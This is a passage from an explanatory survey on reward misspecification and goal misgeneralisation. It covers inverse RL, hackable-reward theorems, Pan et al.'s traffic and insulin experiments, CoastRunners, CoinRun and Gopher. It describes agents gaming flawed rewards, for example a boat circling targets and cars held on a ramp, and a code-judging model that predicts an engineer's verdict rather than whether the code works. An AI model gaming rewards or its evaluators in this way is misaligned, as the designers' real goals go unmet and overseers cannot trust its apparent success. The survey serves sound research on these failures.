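| Method | Share of the possible reward, average over all agents | Correct predictions of the optimal agent's moves in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
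| Learn both together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both together, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last method predicts the agent's moves best but recovers almost none of its reward. This is a practical example of the theorem, because a wrong planner and a wrong reward can together predict behaviour well. Starting from an optimal planner makes the predictions somewhat less accurate but keeps the inferred reward close to the true one.

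Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but not as well as knowing the right one. For the optimal agent, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The same calculation recovered only 8.7% when the agent was noisily rational. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what we know about human biases. Their agents were all simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the methods would work on people.

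### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

An assumed planner is never exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in it leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors the standard assumptions tolerate. Assuming perfect optimality tolerates none. If the observer instead assumes noisy rationality, they can still identify the right optimal policies as long as the real agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. But to recover the agent's full ranking of policies, they can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is.

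The guarantee holds only if the agent takes the best actions more often than any others, which excludes the failures we want to diagnose. If the corridor agent's goal is to get the coin but it walks the other way nine times out of ten, it takes the worse action most often, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Some errors are harmful however small they are. The discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, is one example. Suppose a reward function pays 900 for entering a room and charges 1,000 for leaving on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel:

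900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will therefore treat this reward function as equivalent to one without the payments. But if the factor is actually 0.91, a visit to the room is worth 900 − 910 = −10, which outweighs a coin worth 1. Larger payments would have the same effect with a smaller error in the discount factor.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a general version. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies the same way. If the observer has the discount factor wrong by any amount, the standard assumptions cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one, and at that distance the two are almost unrelated. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about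 where actions lead. Assuming noisy rationality also gives no useful guarantee if the observed policy contains errors, however small.

These results concern guarantees, so typical errors may be much smaller. The proofs also allow almost any reward function, including strange ones like the payments for the room. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out such functions in advance might avoid some of the negative results, but the observer would then have to be sure that the agent's true reward was not one of those ruled out.

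### Stating the assumption openly

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about the reward or the planner, which the observer can't deduce from the behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share some normative assumptions.

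Recent methods for inferring goals or limits also depend on such assumptions, and some state them explicitly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the researcher declares how far each demonstrator may fall short of the optimum, and the method keeps every reward under which the demonstrator stays within that limit. In the test with the coin equally likely to be at either end, "always right" falls 0.5 short if the reward is for the coin, so a limit of 0.4 rules that reward out and a limit of 0.6 keeps it. The method makes it easy to see how the conclusion depends on the limit, but the limit still has to come from outside the recordings.

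*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) instead infers an agent's limits from recordings of it working with a partner. A model predicts how the two would behave together for each set of actions the agent might be capable of, and the method favours the sets whose predictions match the recordings. The partner's behaviour is also evidence, since a partner may respond differently to an agent that cannot do something. But treating a missing action as a sign of inability depends on the model's assumption that both are boundedly rational.

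In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. They derive bounds on its behaviour, assuming that a model of the world guides it. Such predictions may be enough for some safety decisions. A developer who only needs to know whether the agent will go right in the next building doesn't have to know why, though the reason matters when choosing a fix.

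### What changes when the agent is a trained program?

The theorem assumes that the observer has only the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how more information can help. Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

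If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The two versions have different aims, even though they make the same choice in this hand. We can learn her aim from the code only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, which the name doesn't guarantee.

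Developers have a trained agent's reward code, training data and weights. They can also train many agents on different rewards and record which policy each reward produces. But this maps *training rewards* to policies, whereas a planner maps the reward the agent actually pursues to a policy. If an agent rewarded for reaching a coin always moves right, the developers still don't know whether it learned to pursue the right-hand end or learned to pursue the coin badly.

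Learning a planner from known rewards has the same difficulty. We can often find tasks in which we are confident of what people want, but for a trained agent the obvious known reward is the one used in training. Treating that reward as the agent's own goal rules out goal misgeneralisation in advance, although it is one of the diagnoses we are trying to distinguish.

The weights contain more information than the behaviour does, but they don't have named variables like those in Alice's code. A researcher might find a number inside the corridor agent's network that rises whenever a coin is on the left. To call it the agent's estimate of the coin's position, the researcher would also need to show that the rest of the network uses it that way.

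## When is a reward misspecified?

Developers can usually read the code that computes the training reward, so it may seem that they could check the reward without knowing anything about the agent. But whether a reward is wrong depends on which policies the agent can follow. Suppose there are three policies with these scores:

| Policy | Intended objective (U) | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
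| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

The reward works well for an agent that can follow only A and B. The agent earns the most by following B, which is also what the designers want, so its regret is 0. If the agent can also follow C, perhaps because it has a larger network or has trained for longer, the same reward leads it to C, where it scores 0 on the objective when it could have scored 2.

### Hackable rewards

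Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that includes the feasible set. A reward and an objective are *hackable* relative to a set of policies, in a given environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

U(π) > U(π′) and R(π) < R(π′)

where R(π) is the training reward that π collects on average. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*. The example reward is unhackable relative to {A, B} and hackable relative to {A, B, C}, because B scores higher than C on the objective and lower on the reward. Ties on either score don't count.

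Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. To earn more reward, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms. At worst, it stops cleaning the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off and the reward is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two clean.

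That assumes the robot's plan leaves nothing to chance. Suppose the robot may also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads. On average, this plan gets a reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen gets no reward but is worth 1. The reward for the attic and bedroom is now hackable too, because the coin-toss plan gets more reward than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

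Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment they consider, a reward is unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the objective does, or if either the reward or the objective gives every policy the same score. Stochastic policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities.

The proof is simplest for agents that can toss a coin before a run and remember the result. Suppose a reward is unhackable and neither score is constant. Some policy must be best on both scores, since otherwise the best policy on one and the best on the other would form a hackable pair. For the same reason, some policy must be worst on both. We can then rescale the scores so that the best policy gets 1 on each and the worst gets 0.

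Now suppose another policy gets 0.3 on the objective and 0.7 on the reward. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best and worst policies gets 0.5 on both. It does better than the other policy on the objective and worse on the reward, which makes the pair hackable and contradicts the assumption. A suitably weighted coin gives the same contradiction for any policy whose two scores differ. So each policy's two rescaled scores must be equal, and the objective and the reward must rank the policies identically.

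An agent without memory can't toss a coin once and stick to the result, so in a corridor it would choose left or right again at each step. For such agents, the proof uses the fact that a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless both scores increase in exactly the same direction as these frequencies change, some small change raises one score and lowers the other. Any set that contains a policy and every policy close to it allows that change. The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones are both of this kind, so restricting the agent to either doesn't prevent one score from rising while the other falls.

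A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so a small difference between the reward and the objective need not reverse any pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, there is always an unhackable reward that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the objective does. In the example, a reward of 0 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C would qualify, because it treats A and C as equal but reverses no pair.

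*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem. The original fails for a set of only two policies, such as A and B, because a reward can only rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them. The corrected version requires that the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. Even then, the theorem shows only that a safe imperfect reward exists, and a developer would need to know a lot about the objective to find it.

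A hackable reward doesn't always lead to a bad result. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, because it counts policies that training would hardly ever find. For example, a reward for washing dishes would be hackable if some policy solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, even though an agent trained to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn that policy. Almost every practical reward is hackable relative to the set of all stochastic policies, so knowing that a reward is hackable doesn't help distinguish bad rewards from good ones.

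A narrower set of policies gives a more useful answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises the repaired reward. This compares the result of ideal training with the reference policy, but it doesn't cover the policies an agent might follow if training stops early.

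### What happens as agents become more capable?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the effects of flawed rewards change as training becomes able to find a wider range of policies. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured the agents' performance with a separate "true" reward, which serves as U.

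They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the training reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
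| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

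The clearest abrupt change came in a simulation where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the reward was average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

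Even the smallest network could presumably have represented a policy as simple as stopping a car. If so, network size changed which policies training found. A good result with a small network is therefore weak evidence that the same reward is safe for a larger one.

Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward with too small a penalty for jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, more precise actions lowered the true reward while the training reward stayed about the same. In the epidemic simulation, more testing of the population gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

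In most cases, the training reward and the true reward were positively correlated across runs of the same agent, even where the true reward fell as networks grew. Both can happen because the correlation covers only the behaviour the agent already shows. A comparison of the two scores for A and B alone would show perfect agreement.

The researchers designed the nine rewards to be flawed, so we can't use the five failures out of nine to estimate how often real rewards fail. They also note that a larger network doesn't always make an agent more capable.

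A correct reward can lead to a similar failure if the agent trains in an inaccurate simulator. By 1995, robotics researchers had described controllers that worked in simulation but not in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the failure as a reversal, in which one of two policies earns more reward in the simulator and the other earns more in reality. The paper proves a result for simulators that matches the one for stochastic policies, and also limits how large the reversals can be. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001. If the agent effectively plans 10 steps ahead and one policy earns over 0.1 more than another in the simulator, the other cannot earn over 0.1 more in reality. At 100 steps, this limit rises to 10, because it grows with the square of the planning horizon. A developer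 should therefore check the simulator before blaming the reward for a failure outside it.

### Leaving things out of the reward

In the epidemic simulation, one of the flawed rewards left out political cost. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies when such omissions do harm. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

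One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0.

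| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Training reward | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the reward helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and increasing them is worth the loss of diversity and well-being. Once all four attributes reach 5, further optimisation does harm.

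Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed reward that leaves out an attribute eventually does harm if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds less utility per unit of resources as it increases. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If it can fall without limit, utility can drop below any level. In the example, the omitted attribute can't fall below 0, so utility never drops below 14.1.

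The harm disappears if the agent must hold the omitted attributes constant whenever it raises the listed ones. The reward is still incomplete, but under this constraint any gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. However, there may be no gain available, since keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement already make the best use of the other 2. To impose the constraint, the designers would also need to know which attributes they had omitted.

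Alternatively, the designers can keep updating the reward so that it includes the attributes that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves utility as long as the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a flawed reward can be useful if the agent's capability is limited. The paper compares agents with a baseline agent that has no information about its environment or what the designers want, such as a robot whose network has random weights. Such a robot will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A very capable agent that maximises a flawed reward can do far more damage.

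Marklund and colleagues first prove that a safe reward for such an agent must contain at least a certain amount of information about the designers' preferences. The required amount grows as good outcomes become rarer and as each outcome becomes harder to bring about. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, agents that maximise an unrelated reward reliably score about 0.01, and no particular outcome is achievable in more than one environment in a million. The bound is then only about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. They argue that real tasks need vastly more, since a full record of one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that the agent can learn nothing about how good one outcome is from how good another is, which makes preferences unusually hard to specify.

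Their result about limited capability uses a number λ for how hard the agent optimises. The agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to

(probability at the start) × e^(λ × reward)

Here λ plays the same role as β in the model of a noisily optimal demonstrator. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, of which 500 score like A, 499 like B and one like C. The agent starts by picking among them at random.

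| λ | Chance of choosing C | Average score on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.68 |
| 2 | 42% | 1.10 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.12 |

A little optimisation mostly moves the agent from A to B, and more optimisation moves it to C. Marklund and colleagues call this pattern "Goldilocks' Law". They prove that for any limit, however small, on how much information a reward contains about the designers' preferences, some reward within that limit beats the baseline at some value of λ, provided that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in practice.

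The theorem doesn't guarantee that every flawed reward has a useful setting of λ. If the reward were 2 for policies like A and 1 for those like B, any λ above 0 would lower the average score. A developer who can't measure the objective also can't tell when to stop optimising. Developers often limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its original version or by ending training early.

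### What evidence supports the diagnosis?

The score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is one of the best-known examples of a misspecified reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI trained an agent using the score as its reward. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

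To conclude that a reward is misspecified, we need evidence that the agent earned a high reward, did badly on the intended objective, and could have achieved that objective.

The boat's score shows that its reward was high, so the agent had learned to earn the reward it was trained on. This is evidence against goal misgeneralisation. If the designers wanted the boat to finish, its circling shows that it did badly on their objective.

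Evidence that the agent could have finished is harder to get. Human players can finish the course, but that doesn't show that this network could have learned to. If the network could not, and everything else it could do was equally useless to the designers, the reward did no harm relative to the agent's feasible set. Training the same network with a reward for progress along the course would test this directly. If the network then finishes, training can produce the better policy.

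The developer should then calculate how many points the finishing boat would have earned under the original score. If it would have earned more than the circling boat, the reward ranked the two correctly and training failed to find the better policy. The comparison with human players suggests that circling earns more, but average players may miss many targets. DeepMind (2020) says that the reward for targets made circling the optimal policy. Confirming this would require comparing circling with the highest-scoring way to finish, which may involve hitting as many targets as possible along the way.

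### Was finishing the race really the objective?

One could object that the designers' objective is itself a reconstruction. Someone who has watched the boat can choose an objective that makes its behaviour a failure, just as they can choose a feasible set that excuses it. For any policy π, let the objective U be 0 for π and 1 for some other achievable policy. Then π has a regret of 1, so we can describe any behaviour as a failure if the agent could have done anything else.

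Accounts of CoastRunners differ about the objective. DeepMind describes it as finishing the race as quickly as possible. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) says the researchers expected a high score to lead the agent to finish, but it also describes their goal as training a model to play the game. If the goal was to score points, the agent did better than people.

The objection is fairly weak here. CoastRunners is a racing game, which is evidence about the objective that doesn't depend on what the agent did. OpenAI also attributed the behaviour to a faulty reward. It made that judgement after seeing the behaviour, but people can often recognise an outcome they don't want without having thought to rule it out beforehand.

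It is less clear whether the reward in the insulin experiment is misspecified. Pan and colleagues trained the agent to reduce the patient's health risk, but used the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, since a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest plan. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which cost more than it saved in emergency visits. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might consider this an improvement. The reward that is misspecified for the poorer patient may therefore be right for this one, even though the agent and its feasible set are the same.

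The objective can also change from one request to the next. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that AI assistants often fail because they pursue the wrong objective for the situation, for example by being helpful when privacy should have come first. The paper distinguishes this failure from a lack of ability and from a poor estimate of the right objective.

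Developers can reduce the risk of hindsight bias by writing down the objective before they see what the agent does. If they have already seen it, they can show recordings of a boat circling and a boat finishing the race to people who know the task but not which behavior the agent learned, and ask which one the designers wanted.

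## What do demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation show?

To demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, researchers train an agent in a situation where two goals earn the same reward, then change the situation so that the goals require different behaviour. If the agent competently pursues the unintended goal, they conclude that it learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. But the agent may have been unable to pursue the intended goal, and the published demonstrations vary in how well they rule this out.

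### What the definitions assume about ability

Langosco and colleagues require goal-directed movements and low reward in the new setting, but they don't say what the reward must be low compared with. If the coin lies behind a solid wall, every policy scores 0, so the low reward isn't the agent's fault. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had this problem in their experiments because some of their mazes had no solution. As a benchmark, they used the score of agents trained only on mazes of the test kind, which they took as the highest anyone could expect. Without such a benchmark, readers would naturally take "low" to mean low compared with any policy possible in the environment.

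Shah and colleagues also require that the model was capable of achieving the intended goal. They count a model as capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well, and can do so quickly compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning may mean changing the prompt or training on a small amount of extra data. The feasible set is therefore larger than the set of inducible policies, which allow only an added input, but smaller than the set of everything the network could represent. The researchers call this definition provisional and give no number for "quickly". An agent that would need 200 million steps to learn a task from scratch is presumably capable of it if 1 million further steps are enough, but it is unclear whether the agent still counts as capable if it needs 100 million.

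They make the set explicit in a toy example without a neural network. An assistant books flights for Alice by weighting cost, number of stops and night travel, then picking the flight with the highest total. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant infers 1, −5 and 2 from her past bookings. Both predict those bookings, because her wish to avoid a stop decided them all. Alice then has a choice of two non-stop flights, one by day at a cost of 4 and one at night at a cost of 8.

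| Weights | Day flight | Night flight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | −4 | −8 − 3 = −11 | Day |
| The assistant's | 4 | 8 + 2 = 10 | Night |

Shah and colleagues treat any change to the three weights as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of choosing as Alice would. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that would need a feature it doesn't have. Anyone can work out what the assistant could have done because it has only three weights, each with a clear meaning, but nobody can do this by looking at the millions of numbers in a neural network.

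*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition of goal misgeneralisation. The agent must be optimal for the training objective in all the training situations. In new situations, it must be optimal for some other objective and score far below the best policy for the training objective. That policy is the best possible one given only what the agent observes.

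The three definitions differ in how they classify agents that fail to detect the coin for different reasons. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be at either end of the corridor, and two agents always go right. One has a camera that never shows the coin. The other has a good camera, but its network never learned to recognise the coin and would need almost complete retraining to do so. If a score of 0.5 counts as low and always going right counts as goal-directed, the definitions classify the two agents as follows.

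| Definition | Feasible set | Does the agent with the bad camera misgeneralise its goal? | Does the agent with the untrained eye? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Not stated, but apparently all possible policies | Yes | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | Policies within reach of quick tuning | No | No |
| Friedl and colleagues | Policies that use what the agent observes | No | Yes |

### Moving the coin

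In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

The agent still ran, jumped and dodged well in the new levels, so they had not simply confused it. But it could dodge enemies without being able to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

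The best evidence of ability comes from other agents. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in the test. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins throughout it. A network of this kind can therefore represent a coin-seeking policy, and training on slightly different data can find it. These results don't show that the original agent's weights could produce coin-seeking behaviour.

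Two further results bear on whether the original agent noticed the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it on the way to the end. Their agent missed it less often than that, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its movements. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their own agent, its score hardly changed, which suggests that the coin had almost no influence. The agent may have been able to see the coin and ignored it, or it may have recognised coins only beside the end wall, if at all. If the second explanation is right, the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation would be a capability failure under the definition that requires ability.

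Langosco and colleagues narrowed down where the agent was heading. Their network has two outputs, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest just before the end wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall.

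To test this, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right, past the place that the critic rated highest. "Go right" therefore describes the actor better than "go to the wall". The result also makes it harder to speak of the agent's goal, because the actor and critic are outputs of one network but imply different goals.

### Is the agent pursuing a goal or following a rule?

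A fixed rule to press the right arrow produces the same walk as the goal of reaching the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them with a method from Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which compares two explanations of a recorded path. An "agent" in this sense pursues a goal, and a "device" reacts to what is in front of it. The calculation has three steps:

1. List the possible goals. For each one, work out how probable the path would be if an agent pursued that goal with occasional random moves, and average the results.
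2. List the possible devices, do the same for each, and average the results.
3. Call the path goal-directed if the average for agents is higher.

As a simplified example, suppose the coin is at the left and the recording shows four steps to the right along the corridor. An agent or device makes its preferred move with probability 0.9 and each of the two other moves with probability 0.05. An explanation that favours going right gives this path a probability of 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and one that favours another move gives it a probability near zero. The devices are "always left", "always right" and "stay", so their average is about a third of 0.656.

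| Goals on the list | Average for agents | Average for devices | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end, right end | 0.328 | 0.219 | Agent |
| Left end, right end, coin | 0.219 | 0.219 | Tie |
| Left end, right end, coin, starting cell | 0.164 | 0.219 | Device |

The path is the same in every row. Adding goals that don't explain it lowers the average for agents and changes the verdict.

The researchers tried the full method in a 20-by-20 grid. Their list of goals contained every accessible square, plus whichever square held the true goal in each run. The devices could detect only whether the next square was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and had a fixed move for each. The researchers averaged over all levels of randomness instead of choosing one. They then applied the method to four kinds of scripted path.

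| Scripted path | Probability that an agent produced it |
|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until it meets a memorised route, then along that route | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The method distinguished efficient travel from wandering, as intended. But none of the paths came from a trained agent, and the devices were very simple. With four kinds of cell and four moves, there are 4⁴ = 256 devices, compared with at most about 400 goals. Adding a single device that stores the best next move from every cell to the usual place could remove the advantage of the agent explanation. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful lists of goals are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

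Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards still applies, because the list of explanations includes no systematically bad planners. Classifying a system as an "agent" also doesn't show that it could have reached the true goal.

### When the test itself shows some ability

An agent's ability is easier to establish if it does part of what the designers wanted during the test. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. It could evidently open chests, but it may have been unable to compare the number of keys it held with the number of chests left, since training had never required this.

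Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that other researchers had built to learn by watching. In a simulated 3D world full of obstacles, the agent has to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changes from run to run. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In some of its training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and to keep to the same order after the expert had gone.

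For the test, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe the rewards it was losing.

The agent's success with the expert shows that it could find its way around obstacles and remember an order. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they classed as a failure of capability. But to succeed with the expert, the agent only had to follow it and remember the order. With the anti-expert, the agent also had to treat lost reward as a sign that its partner was wrong, then find the order by trial and error. It may never have learned to do this in training, because it could succeed by copying the expert.

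A run without a partner would show whether the agent could find the order alone. It could have improved its score without that skill, since standing still would usually have earned about 0. It also had information that the corridor agent lacked, because losing rewards during the run was evidence that something had changed. Anyone excusing the failure has to claim that the agent could not use this information to stop following its partner. The experiment doesn't refute that claim, though it is narrower than claiming that the agent lacked the information.

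Shah and colleagues asked Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt described a computer system that asks for unknown values and gives the answer once it has them all. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it asked redundant questions. In one exchange, the user asked for 6 + 2 and Gopher replied, "What's 6?" When the user answered 6, Gopher gave the correct total.

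Gopher could therefore do the sum, and the user's reply had added no information. The researchers describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. A rival explanation is that Gopher could not skip the question with those ten examples in its prompt. Adding an example with no unknowns and then trying other expressions would test this. Changing the prompt counts as quick tuning, so success would show that Gopher has the ability the researchers' definition requires.

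### Is this different from a misspecified reward?

Langosco and colleagues separate the two diagnoses as Richard Ngo does, by applying the reward to the behaviour in the new setting. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish incorrect feedback from feedback that was correct but consistent with several goals.

Both versions need a reward that applies outside the training situations. The record of training rewards isn't enough, because "coin" and "right-hand end" fit it equally well. Friedl and colleagues call an environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, and the two objectives diverge enough in other situations, the method may return an agent that pursues the wrong objective in those situations.

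If the designers had wanted the agent to reach the right-hand end, a coin-seeking agent with the same training record would be the one that misgeneralised. So something other than the training record has to determine which objective was correct.

In CoinRun, the reward code specifies the intended goal, because it rewards the agent for touching the coin wherever the coin is. The intended goal is less clear in a maze where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. For Gopher, the ten examples leave the intended goal open, but the written instruction to answer once all the values are known settles it.

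When people supply the reward, the specification may depend on how they would have rated an answer. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative regardless of harm. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, and if they would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave the diagnosis open because one of the model's developers guessed that raters disagreed about such answers.

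Even perfect feedback during training can leave more than one diagnosis open. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training code but would miss subtle faults in harder code. A model that predicts whether the code works and a model that predicts what the engineer will say do equally well in training, but they give different answers on harder code when the engineer would miss a fault.

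Suppose training produces the model that predicts the engineer's verdict. If the specification is "agree with the engineer", it still earns full reward on the harder code, and the reward is misspecified. If the specification is "say whether the code works", the model has misgeneralised. The model, its training record and its answers are the same in both cases.

The terms don't clearly separate goal misspecification from goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes many cases of goal misspecification to under-specification, which Shah and colleagues consider the source of goal misgeneralisation. The paper also notes that an agent can have both failures at once.

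A developer can usefully ask whether the existing source of reward would give the right answer in the new situation. The CoinRun code would still reward the agent for reaching the coin, so adding levels with the coin elsewhere corrects the agent. The engineer would misjudge harder code, so adding it to training with the engineer's labels would reward wrong answers. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will learn to reproduce the evaluator's judgement. The developer can check the source of reward by running the code or questioning the engineer, without knowing what the agent was able to do.

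### How strong is the evidence?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, considers the evidence for misspecified goals strong but the evidence for goal misgeneralisation fairly speculative. All the review's examples of goal misgeneralisation came from demonstrations rather than deployed systems, and some used crude differences between training and test, such as a maze where the cheese was always in the same corner during training. Hadshar found no evidence of real-world harm.

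Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it occurs. They did not design the example of the agent that followed its partner for that purpose, but that agent was also a research system in a simulated world.

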